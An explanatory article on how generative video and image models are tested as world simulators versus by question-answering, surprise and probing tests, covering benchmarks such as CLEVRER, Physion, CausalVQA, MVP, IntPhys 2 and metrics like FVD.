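# Testing generative video and image models as world simulators and as perceivers: how the two kinds of evaluation differ

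## Testing a model by questions and testing it by what it generates

Researchers test what an AI model has learned about the physical world in two main ways. In a *perception test*, also called a discriminative test, they show the model an image or a video and have it answer a question, apply a label or choose among options. In a *simulation test*, they give the model the start of a scene, have it generate what happens next, and score the resulting images or video.

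The two kinds of test suit different models. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images or video along with text and answers in text, so it can be given a perception test without modification but cannot generate images or video of what happens next. A *video generator* takes in text, a starting image, earlier frames or a combination of these, and outputs video. An *image generator* takes in text, often with one or two images, and outputs a still image. Some newer systems, called unified multimodal models, can both answer questions and generate images.

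### The claim that video generators simulate the world

A *world model* predicts how the state of an environment changes, often in response to actions. A *world simulator* is a world model whose generated sequences are meant to stand in for the real environment. Video generators came to be called world simulators largely because of *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its model Sora. OpenAI trained Sora to recover clean video from noisy video, guided by a text description. Sora treats an image as a one-frame video, so it can also generate images. It can start from an existing image or extend a video forwards or backwards in time. OpenAI concluded that scaling up such models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

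OpenAI supported this claim with a set of clips. Scenery kept its three-dimensional shape as the camera moved, and people and objects often, but not always, persisted while out of view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. OpenAI called its evaluation qualitative, gave no score, and listed failures as well as successes. Glass did not shatter properly, food did not always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

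The view caught on anyway. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) credit Sora with popularising it and say that later commercial systems such as Veo and Seedance have made it more compelling. OpenAI restated the ambition in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) but has since withdrawn the Sora product, which went offline on 26 April 2026.

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 papers on world models for eight things that traditional simulators, such as physics engines and game engines, provide. One is state feedback, which lets a program request an object's position and get a number back. Of the 163 papers that built a system, six offered this for objects or physical quantities while the model was running. The survey's explanation is that world models sample from the visual patterns of their training data, whereas a physics engine calculates what happens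 next. For example, a physics engine has coordinates for a ball that has rolled out of sight, while a typical video generator has to keep track of the ball from the frames so far.

### One scene, tested twice

A fixed camera films a tabletop. A ball rolls from left to right, passes behind a screen, comes out on the far side and knocks over a domino. To handle even this simple scene, a model has to keep the ball existing and moving while it is hidden, and make the domino fall because the ball hits it.

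As a perception item, the tester shows the whole clip and asks, say, "What made the domino fall?", with four answers to choose from. The key says "the ball". It is a *static ground truth*: the tester fixed it before the test, and it is the same for every model. Over $N$ such question-answer pairs, with $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer and $y_i$ the answer in the key, the score is the mean accuracy:

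$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Marking takes little effort and the result is unambiguous. But random guessing scores 25% on average with four options, and a model that never followed the ball might still pick "the ball" because a ball is a likely thing to knock dominoes over.

As a simulation item, the model gets only the first frame (ball on the left, screen in the middle, domino upright on the right) and the instruction that the ball rolls to the right at a steady speed. The model then generates a continuation, known as a *rollout*. The tester checks the rollout against conditions such as these:

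1. The ball disappears behind the screen and stays hidden until it reaches the far edge.
2. The same ball comes out, in the same size and colour, after a delay that fits the speed it went in with.
3. The domino stands until the ball touches it.
4. After the contact the domino falls, and falls away from the ball.

Each of these is a *constraint check*. One rollout is not enough, since a generator of this type starts from random noise and gives a different video on every run. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, drew five videos for each of the 72 prompts in their benchmark, Gen-ViRe. With $K$ rollouts $V_1,\dots,V_K$ and $M$ conditions, where $c_j(V_k)$ is 1 if rollout $k$ meets condition $j$ and 0 otherwise, the score is the mean share of constraints met:

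$$\text{Constraint score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j(V_k)$$

Suppose a generator makes five rollouts and meets 15 of the 20 conditions, for a score of 0.75. It could still have got the scene wrong in every rollout, by missing one condition in each. A stricter test that counts only rollouts meeting every condition would then give it zero.

The opposite error is also possible. A video where nothing moves earns a mark for condition 3, because the domino never falls before the ball touches it. Wu and colleagues use the term "outcome hacking" for videos that look correct frame by frame but fail as a process. To address this, they average the questions about static content separately from the questions about order and mechanism, and report the difference. A large positive difference means that the model's score depends largely on static content.

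The instruction needs as much care as the conditions. If it had read "the ball knocks over the domino", a model could have passed by illustrating the sentence. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about a falling apple, which may fall because the model has learned the dynamics of the scene or only because the prompt describes the fall. Wu and colleagues roughly estimated the effect by running the same cases with a bare instruction and with one that spells out the transition. With the more detailed instruction, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 45.4%, and the open-source models they tested gained between 9.9 and 14.8 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from models following long prompts better than short ones, rather than from the physics supplied in the prompt.

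The conditions a generated video must meet can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues also use the example of an apple that the generator must drop from a branch, and they list three possible failures: the apple accelerates upward, splits in mid-air, or follows a straight line instead of a parabola. The first two are fair, but an apple released from rest does fall in a straight line, so a correct video would lose marks under the third. An answer key can contain mistakes too, but a simulation test gives its designer more chances to make them, because the designer has to foresee what a correct video may look like as well as what the right answer is.

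### Two questions inside one slogan

People who favour simulation tests sometimes say that a model should be a simulator, not a passive perceiver. The phrase "passive perceivers" comes from Gen-ViRe (November 2025), where Liu and colleagues used it for conventional vision models, which are specialised for tasks such as finding objects in a picture or tracing their outlines. In February 2026, *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* introduced the benchmark CoW-Bench with a similar contrast but a different target. Its "passive observer" is a model that analyses the images it is given to answer a benchmark's questions, while CoW-Bench treats models as "active simulators".

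A video generator that continues a first frame is "active" only in the sense that it has to produce the scene. It does not intervene in anything, and as Wang, Chen and colleagues point out, such models learn passively from large amounts of video.

The slogan also conflates what the model must produce with what testers score it against. CoW-Bench changes both. The model generates a sequence instead of giving an answer, and testers score that sequence against a list of constraints instead of a static ground truth. CoW-Bench makes the second change because a single right-or-wrong mark misses the gradual physical failures that appear in generated scenes. But benchmarks often make one change without the other.

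WorldReasonBench is the clearest example of a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of test. Each of its 436 test cases has a starting image, an instruction and five to seven question-answer pairs written in advance. The generator makes a video, a VLM watches it and answers the questions, and a separate language-model judge compares those answers with the key. The output is a simulation, but the first score is calculated with the plain accuracy formula from the perception item above. Gen-ViRe also mixes the two. Its reviewers check that each task has one indisputable answer, and for analogy and geometry puzzles the judge looks only at the final picture, so the generated video is marked like an exam answer.

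The standards differ in how many outputs can pass. "Static" is not quite the right word for this difference either, since a list of constraints is also fixed before the test and the same for every model. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, while any number of videos can meet the four conditions for the ball and the domino, whether the ball is fast or slow. A filmed recording of the scene is a stricter standard than the conditions because it rewards videos that resemble one particular run, even though the ball could have rolled a little faster without breaking any physical law.

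Below, whether a test counts as a perception test or a simulation test depends only on the model's output, not on how that output is scored. There are several ways to score it. *PVBench* (2026) extracts physical quantities from the generated video and checks them against physical laws. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of cause and effect, such as the ball and the domino, and changes the physical conditions to see whether the generated video changes too. In other tests, an agent acts inside the generated scene, and the model's score is the agent's success at a task.

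Tests of surprise, which *YoCausal* (2026) reviews, fit the scheme less neatly. Researchers give a model recorded clips and measure how unexpected each one is for the model, for instance by its prediction error or the likelihood it assigns to the clip. They can test a video generator this way without having it produce video for anyone to watch.

| Kind of test | What the model produces | What the testers score it against | With the ball and the domino |
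|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on recorded video | An answer or a choice | An answer key | "What made the domino fall?" |
| Surprise | A measure of how unexpected each clip is | Which clip breaks physics | A clip where the ball never comes out should get the higher value |
| Comparison with a recording | Video | A reference video with the same start | Ball and domino move where and when the filmed ones did |
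| Physical law | Video | An equation, after measurement | The ball does not speed up on a level table |
| Questions on generated video | Video | An answer key | A VLM watches the rollout and answers "Which moved first?" |
| Checklist | Video or key frames | A list of constraints | The four conditions above |
| Controlled change | Two or more videos | The difference that the change should make | Without the ball, the domino stays up |
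| Use by an agent | Video that responds to actions | The agent's success at a task | A robot arm learns to stop the ball in time |

The table does not specify who or what decides whether a condition holds. It may be a person, a measuring program or a *judge model*, which is a VLM that scores another model's output. Scoring a rollout is in effect a perception test for the judge model, and anything it misses affects the generator's score.

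### Why visual quality is a separate matter

The oldest scores for video generators appear nowhere in the table. They measure how real the output looks. The standard one is Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, proposed. The tester takes a set of real videos and a set of generated ones and passes both through I3D, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise human actions. I3D turns every video into a list of numbers, its features. The tester then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set of features and computes the distance between the two:

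$$\text{FVD} = \lVert m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\,C_{\text{real}} + \text{Tr}\,C_{\text{gen}} - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{C_{\text{real}}\,C_{\text{gen}}}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the features, $C$ is their covariance matrix, $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the root is a matrix square root, and the labels mark the real and generated sets. A lower score is better. Unterthiner and colleagues damaged real videos with blur, noise, shuffled frames and splices, and FVD detected the damage. It also agreed well with human raters' judgments of the videos in a large study.

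FVD does roughly what its inventors wanted, but it tests neither perception, because the model answers no questions, nor simulation in the sense used here, because it doesn't check what should have happened from a given start. If a thousand generated continuations were randomly reassigned among their thousand first frames, almost every ball would carry on from the wrong place, but the set of continuations would be the same and so would its FVD. Unterthiner and colleagues saw this limitation and noted that scoring the starting frames together with the continuation makes the mismatch visible. Two older measures, PSNR and SSIM, compare a generated sequence with its own true continuation, frame by frame. That makes them more like the tests against a recording, but they match human judgement of video poorly.

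FVD also measures motion poorly, although a simulator has to get motion right. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Ge and colleagues distorted real videos, applying either the same distortion to every frame or a different one of equal strength to each frame, which made the picture flicker. FVD hardly penalised the flicker. Lee and Kim then split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. With I3D features, the directions tied to appearance contribute more to the distance than those tied to flicker. With features from another network, VideoMAE-v2, the order reverses. This particular weakness therefore comes from I3D, and a better network can fix it, but FVD can't check whether an object moved as it should have, whichever network it uses.

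According to the survey *World Models* (2026), one can halve an FVD score just by selecting videos in which nothing moves. Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes*, found FVD "essentially blind" to content that repeats unrealistically over time, and most useful for comparing close variants of one architecture. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) reports that FVD correlates weakly with performance in planning and control, and that no measure of physical or causal correctness is nearly as widely accepted.

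Visual quality still matters, because if a ball dissolves into a smear behind a screen, nobody can check whether the same ball came out. Benchmarks that grade visual quality have also started to test physics. VBench splits quality into 16 dimensions, such as smooth motion and consistent subject appearance, and its successor, VBench-2.0, adds physical plausibility and common sense. A high total on such a benchmark can still come mostly from visual quality, so the scores for each dimension are more useful than the total.

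### Simulation in still pictures

Although an image generator produces no motion, a tester can still evaluate it as a simulator by asking for the scene in stages. CoW-Bench asks for four key images in chronological order. For video generators, it takes four evenly spaced frames from the finished clip. In both cases, it arranges the four images in a two-by-two grid and has a judge score the grid. For the ball and the domino, the four images would show the ball short of the screen, the screen with no ball visible, the ball touching the domino, and the domino flat on the table.

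The judge can still check several of the conditions from the four pictures: whether the ball keeps its colour, whether the domino is still upright while the ball is hidden, and whether it falls to the correct side. The pictures don't show speed, so the judge can't check whether the ball spent the right amount of time behind the screen. A model could draw all four pictures from knowing the order of events, without any idea of how fast they happen.

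The grid also treats the two kinds of generator differently. Four evenly spaced frames from an eight-second clip are two seconds or more apart, and a domino topples in well under one second. The moment of contact will usually fall between two frames, so the judge cannot tell whether the ball struck the domino or the domino fell on its own. An image generator can depict the contact directly. This difference is relevant to CoW-Bench's overall ranking, in which an image generator, GPT-image-1.5, came first, ahead of every video generator in the comparison.

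## Question-answering tests on recorded videos

The designers of a perception test can calculate the correct answers if a physics engine made the videos, but people have to supply the answers for real footage. Many tests of both kinds go beyond what the video shows, with questions about why something happened, what will happen next, or what would have happened if one of the objects had been missing.

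### Causes, futures and missing objects in CLEVRER

For *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) simulated 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding across a tabletop and colliding. No two objects in a video share the same shape, material and colour, so "the red rubber cube" can only mean one of them. A program wrote about 305,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions are about what the video shows, such as how many objects are moving when it ends. Explanatory questions are about which objects or events were responsible for another event. Predictive questions are about what happens after the video ends, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as if one object had been removed.

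The answers to the predictive questions come from the same simulation as the video. The physics engine ran each scene for seven seconds, and the videos show only the first five. The term "static ground truth" can mislead here because the questions are about how a scene changes, even though the answer key is fixed. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (Xuehai He, 2025) classes question answering as "discriminative world modeling" and includes future prediction and counterfactual thinking among the skills to test. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also distinguishes the format of an answer from the knowledge behind it.

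Yi and colleagues count any event upstream in the causal chain as a cause, even if its effect is indirect. As *PhysMind* (2026) points out, an early collision can redirect an object that only later takes part in the event in question. Answering a counterfactual question also takes more than deleting one event, because removing an object can lead to new events. If the sphere is removed, a cube that it stopped in the video keeps sliding and may hit a cylinder it never reached before.

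Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The others are multiple choice, with two options for predictive questions and up to four for the rest, and several options can be right at once. Yi and colleagues report the share of options that a model judges correctly and the share of questions on which it gets every option right. On counterfactual questions, MAC (V+), an existing model that they adapted, judged 63.5% of the options correctly but got only 25.1% of the questions entirely right. The table gives the percentage of questions answered entirely correctly.

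| Question type | Questions | Random answers | MAC (V+) | NS-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | 29.2 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 79.6 |
| Predictive | 14,298 | 25.5 | 42.9 | 68.7 |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | 10.3 | 25.1 | 42.2 |

NS-DR, Yi and colleagues' own system, finds the objects, predicts their motion with a learned dynamics model, and runs a small program on the resulting list of events to get the answer. So the system with the best scores on this perception test contained a simulator, although it also needed training data, such as object outlines, that would be hard to get for real footage.

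Newer systems take the idea further. *PhysMind* turns the video into an executable world and answers from that, and *Asking the World* (2026) has an agent build a world model and probe it. Both still test on CLEVRER, even though *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists a 2022 system that had already reached 93% on part of it. CLEVRER scores only the answers, so if a system's internal simulation sends an object the wrong way and no question involves that object, the score stays the same.

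### A single yes-or-no question in Physion

In *Physion*, Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked only whether the red object in a simulated clip would touch the yellow one. The clips cover eight kinds of scene, including rows of dominoes, stacks, containers, rolling objects and draping cloth. Contact stands in for outcomes of more interest, such as whether a tower fell over or a bowl held a ball. Each kind of scene has 150 test clips, half of which end in contact. People watched the first 1.5 seconds and were right 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. There were some clips that most people got wrong, often because an object teetered and then went the less likely way.

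Because the question never changes, a model can take the test without understanding language. Bear and colleagues froze each vision model and fitted a simple classifier that turns the model's internal features into a probability of contact. No model that worked from video performed nearly as well as people. Models that received the exact positions and shapes of the objects from the simulator matched people on many scenes. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was extracting a physical description of the scene from the pixels.

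The vision models had a component that predicts future states of the scene. Bear and colleagues fitted the classifier once on features from the opening 1.5 seconds alone and once with the predicted features added. Adding the predicted features did not improve the results. Where these models beat chance, they probably used cues from the opening rather than their own predictions, so a correct answer about the future is weak evidence that a model has simulated it.

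*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested newer video models on the same 1,200 clips and reports that they now match human accuracy but use different strategies from people. Bear and colleagues had suggested a way to detect this difference. If the clips that fool people don't fool a model, the model is probably using different information. This isn't necessarily a defect, since people get those clips wrong, but it means that a human-level score can't be taken as a sign of human-like understanding.

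### Broader suites

CLEVRER and Physion are narrow by design. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* contrasts its own CoW-Bench with perception tests that are much broader than either. UniBench combines more than 50 datasets, which makes it harder for a model to score well because of one favourable dataset. MANBench adds a human reference score, which helps to separate weak models from bad questions. Both tests still expect one right answer per question.

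Combining datasets can also add less new material than expected from the number of items, because some questions and videos repeat. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 video benchmarks and found that near-duplicate questions make up at least half of the items in 63 of them. A tenth of the items across the benchmarks use a video that also appears in another benchmark.

PhysBench specifically tests physical understanding, but *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) objects that it relies mostly on categorical answers, as CLEVRER does. A model can pick the right category without finding the event in the video. The paper's own benchmark therefore requires models to identify what happened, when and where, in six areas of physics, including friction, fluids and collisions. In the example of the ball and the domino, a model would have to identify the collision,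 give its time and locate it in the picture.

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) scores how well a model's written reasoning agrees with a graph of causes and effects, which experts drew for each of the more than 3,000 questions. This catches lucky guesses, although the written reasoning may not be how the model arrived at its answer.

### Real footage in CausalVQA

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) extended causal questions from simulated tabletops to videos of everyday life. Its 779 clips average about 25 seconds and come from cameras that people wore while playing basketball, climbing, cooking or repairing bikes. Each of the 793 questions has five answer options. Some questions are descriptive, and the other four types require causal reasoning: anticipation (what happens next), planning, counterfactual, and hypothetical (what else could happen in such a scene).

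A test like this is easy to score but takes a lot of work to build. Sixteen annotators wrote 3,764 questions, and AI models drafted the wrong options. Foss and colleagues then removed about 39% of the questions because a language model could answer them without the video, and removed more after reviewers found errors. Finally, they had 15 people answer each version of every remaining question and dropped the 14% of items where the most common answer differed from the key.

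CausalVQA removed the questions that most people got "wrong". Nobody can replay a basketball game with one pass changed, so the answer key for its counterfactual questions amounts to what most people believe would have happened. A model with better physical judgement than most people therefore has little chance to show it. CLEVRER doesn't have this problem, because its designers control the simulation.

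| Question type | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 90.63 | 76.04 | 64.58 |
| Anticipation | 83.54 | 45.19 | 37.02 |
| Planning | 83.99 | 68.76 | 53.87 |
| Counterfactual | 76.57 | 49.45 | 47.20 |
| Hypothetical | 75.92 | 52.23 | 34.32 |
| All | 84.78 | 61.66 | 50.95 |

The model and human scores in this table (all in per cent) are not quite comparable. A model earns a point only if it answers two versions of the question correctly, the second with reworded wrong options in a different order. People did not have to do this, because nobody saw both versions. With ordinary scoring, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 71.63%, 13 points behind people instead of 23. Foss and colleagues also gave it only ten frames per clip and switched off its reasoning mode. Even with ordinary scoring, it gets only 57.21% on anticipation, 26 points behind people.

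### Right answers without watching

Foss and colleagues also tested people who saw only the last frame of each clip. These people got 71.83% right, almost exactly what Gemini 2.5 Flash got from ten frames with ordinary scoring. In everyday scenes, one frame is often enough to predict what comes next. For example, a player with bent knees and a raised ball is about to shoot. A question about the future can therefore end up testing only whether someone can interpret a still image, and designers probably can't prevent that entirely with natural footage.

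The other common shortcut is to answer from the wording alone. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, got 25.09% on CausalVQA's paired score without any video input. The chance baseline for that score depends on how a model guesses. Picking at random among five options passes both versions of a question 4% of the time, while keeping the same randomly chosen meaning through the rewording passes 20% of the time. Rewording the options therefore penalises erratic guessing much more than consistent guessing.

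Song and colleagues measured how common such shortcuts are. They took the accuracy of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash with (usually) 32 frames per video, and compared it with "attackers" that had less to go on. The first attackers saw only the answer options. Others also got the question, then other questions from the same benchmark, then a single frame or written captions, and finally shuffled or shortened video. If $a$ is the best attacker's accuracy at or below a given level of access and $s$ the reference model's, the benchmark "breaks" at the first level where

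$$a \geq s - 0.05$$

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke under attacks that used no images. Another 27 broke under attacks that used one frame or captions, and 38 withstood every attack. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran both tests of timing, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 34% broke without any image, compared with 19% of the older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or polish many of the questions, leave clues in the text.

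Some of these figures overstate the problem, because a benchmark also fails when the reference model scores barely above chance. In that case, the questions may be too hard for the model. Shuffling the frames is also an imperfect test of timing, because a model can sometimes work out the original order. If a ball rolls steadily from left to right, for example, the model can reorder the frames by the ball's position.

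### A minimal pair, worked through

Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, attack the problem through the scoring. Their benchmark, MVP, has 55,000 multiple-choice examples from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and clips from psychology-style tests of intuitive physics. Each video has a near-twin with the same question and the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it is right about both:

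$$\text{Pair score} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{A} = y_i^{A}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{B} = y_i^{B}]$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs, and $A$ and $B$ are the two videos in a pair. The other symbols mean the same as in the accuracy formula.

A suitable pair of videos shows a ball and a domino. In video A, the ball comes out from behind a screen and knocks over the domino. In video B, a hidden thread pulls the domino over just before the ball arrives. Both videos have the same first and last frames. The question is "Which happened first?", and the options are "the ball touched the domino" and "the domino began to fall".

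| What the model does | Video A | Video B | Accuracy per video | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the likelier story from the wording | Right | Wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Looks only at the last frame | Same answer as for B | Same answer as for A | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each video | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the motion | Right | Right | 100% | 100% |

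Under ordinary scoring, the first three models get the same score. Pair scoring gives zero to both models that use a shortcut, less than the coin-tosser gets. It penalizes consistent guessers much more than CausalVQA's pairs do, because CausalVQA keeps the video and the right answer the same within a pair and changes only the wording of the options.

People score 92.9% on MVP, while the best open-source model that Krojer and colleagues tested scored 40.2%. Chance is 25%. We can estimate the share $k$ of pairs that the model truly resolves by assuming that it guesses on the rest. If it guesses at random on each video, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so $k$ is about 20%. If it gives both videos in a pair the same answer, it gains nothing from the pairs it guesses on, so $k$ is about 40%. Under these assumptions, the same model would have scored between about 60% and 70% if each video had been scored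 separately.

A pair of videos prevents a model from answering based on one frame only if no single frame tells the two videos apart. If the domino had stayed upright in video B and the question had been whether it fell, the last frame would have been enough. *TimeBlind* (2026) avoids this problem by using 600 pairs with identical static content that differ only in timing. Each pair has complementary questions, so a preference for one wording cannot help. Of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best told both videos in a pair apart 48.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for people.

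### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The model scores on CausalVQA and MVP date from mid-2025 and those on TimeBlind from February 2026, so they all predate the current generation of models. The new test that Song and colleagues assembled from their audit is a better guide. They removed items that small models could answer, many of them through shortcuts, and kept 840 of the hardest items whose answers another model, Claude Opus 5, confirmed against the frames.

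On this set, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 79.3% and human volunteers scored 55.0%. On the spatial and physical questions, they scored 80.4% and 56.0%. GPT-6-Astra scored 18.7% when given only the text, so most of its score depends on the video. It also used tools to jump to particular times in the video and arrange frames in grids. Such tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by about 20 points. None of the nine open models scored above 19.0%, but the screening had removed many items that small models get right, so that figure understates their ability.

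These results don't settle whether the newest models can solve minimal pairs. Song and colleagues' questions are hard for people, whereas minimal pairs are easy for them. A model might beat people at questions where it helps to search through hundreds of frames and still miss a difference in timing that people notice at once. The low scores on minimal pairs come from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models that newer ones have since replaced.

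### One answer at a time

Questions with a fixed answer key are easy to mark, give the same result for the same answer every time, and work for people as well as models. They can also cover things no camera recorded, such as what the ball did behind the screen or what would have happened without it. But if the key leaks, a high score may reflect memorized answers. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* guards against this for CausalVQA by keeping the answers private and scoring submissions itself.

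Such tests don't show whether a model can predict how a whole scene unfolds without contradicting itself. Suppose a model answers one question by saying that the ball stopped behind the screen and another by saying that the ball knocked over the domino. Both answers can't be true, but the model still gets one point out of two, the same as a model that briefly lost track of the ball. CLEVRER's stricter score detects some contradictions among the options of one question, but none between questions. Physion scores a single yes-or-no answer per scene, so a model could predict the wrong speed and order for a tower's fall and still earn full marks if it correctly predicts that the red object ends up touching the yellow one.

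Adding questions would help only up to a point. A CLEVRER video runs for five seconds at 25 frames a second, so checking one object's position in every frame would take 125 questions. A video generator has to place the object somewhere in each of those frames, whether or not a question covers it.

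## Tests of surprise and of internal representations

Researchers can also test a model on finished videos without asking it questions. In a test of surprise, they check whether an impossible video is more unexpected for the model than a possible one. In a probing test, they record the network's internal activity as it processes each video, then check whether a simple classifier can use that activity to identify the possible videos.

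### From infants to IntPhys

Tests of surprise come from a method in developmental psychology called *violation of expectation*. A psychologist shows an infant two versions of a scene that differ in a single event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again. Infants who look longer when it doesn't come out presumably expected the ball to keep existing. Looking time can also reflect a simple visual preference, so psychologists usually run some trials beforehand to get the infant used to the scene (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025).

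In 2018, Ronan Riochet and colleagues turned the method into an AI benchmark called IntPhys. Its short computer-generated videos test whether models expect objects to persist while hidden, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Models may train only on possible videos because, according to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a model also trained on impossible ones might learn to identify them by a statistical trace unrelated to physics. IntPhys has two scores. The relative error rate compares matched videos, while the absolute error rate requires possible videos to be rated more plausible than impossible ones across the whole test set. Doing well on the absolute score is harder because some possible scenes are difficult to predict.

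### How V-JEPA's surprise is calculated

Garrido and colleagues applied the method to V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers (a *representation*), and its predictor fills in the representation of hidden parts of the video. V-JEPA trains on ordinary footage such as cooking tutorials. Because it never has to reproduce pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details.

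To measure surprise at time $t$, Garrido and colleagues give V-JEPA $C$ frames, have it predict the representation of the next $M$ frames, and compare this with the representation of what the video really shows:

$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and $g$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the real video, of which only the future frames count. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The window then moves on by two frames, and the average over all windows is the video's surprise, $\bar{S}$. Over $P$ matched pairs, the score is the share in which the impossible video gets the higher value:

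$$\text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}\left[\bar{S}(V_i^{\text{impossible}}) > \bar{S}(V_i^{\text{possible}})\right]$$

On the object-permanence videos of IntPhys, the mean surprise was only slightly higher for impossible videos (about 0.57) than for possible ones (about 0.56), with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 from video to video. If the values are normally distributed, a random impossible video would have a higher surprise than a random possible one only about 65% of the time. Comparing each impossible video with its matching possible one cancels out the effect of how predictable the scene is. Scored this way, V-JEPA got 98% of IntPhys pairs right.

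V-JEPA scored lower on two other benchmarks, with 66% on GRASP, which tests ten properties in simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, whose paired videos show real objects. The InfLevel score is hard to interpret because two of the three properties it tests, gravity and solidity, depend on an earlier clip that shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA can't take in that much video. On the third property, object permanence, a smaller V-JEPA scored 72%. V-JEPA's failure on GRASP's collisions is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it did no better than networks with random weights.

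Those untrained networks scored 58% on GRASP's videos about support, apparently because of accidental differences between the paired videos, so 50% isn't always the right baseline for chance. For GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues also picked the number of context frames that gave each model its highest score on each property, so the results are best cases.

The effect also appears in a model trained differently from V-JEPA. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found comparable scores for SALT, which learns to predict the representations of a fixed "teacher" network.

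### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) considered the original IntPhys benchmark saturated and built a harder one, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos. The scenes look realistic, the camera often moves, and objects stay hidden for longer. It keeps the three principles of IntPhys and adds solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other.

Each scene comes as a set of four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes course or carries straight on. Changing course is possible only when the brick is there, and carrying straight on only when it isn't. A model that predicts one motion better regardless of the brick therefore scores 50%.

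| Tested on the videos | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | not reported | 96.44 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 |
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 |

The human score comes from the harder version of the task, in which people rated one video at a time, while the model scores are the best of several runs. Gemini answered a question about each video, so its result comes from a perception test. The other models took the surprise test. VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, and Cosmos is a video generator.

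V-JEPA may have learned some physics despite its drop from 98% to 54%. Bordes and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to limited memory. The models typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time, so if an object is hidden for longer than that, the input contains no evidence that it should still be there. But the models also did poorly with a fixed camera, the setting closest to the older benchmarks. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

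### When surprise tracks something else

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used the same crossed design to test what V-JEPA 2's surprise depends on. In its simulated clips, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the opening. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

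Across 256 configurations, stopping produced the higher average error in both settings. The impossible clips were therefore more surprising than the possible ones over the opening, as they should be, but less surprising on the platform. A test with only openings would have made V-JEPA 2 look competent. Hristov and colleagues used separate scenes to set a single cut-off for classifying clips as impossible. With that cut-off, the model got 81% right over openings and 27% over platforms, and it flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

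The error also depends on appearance. Using clips from Physion++, the successor to Physion, Hristov and colleagues changed a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's error with edits that break no physical law. The error rose when they repeated a single frame for the whole clip and fell when they shifted the colours.

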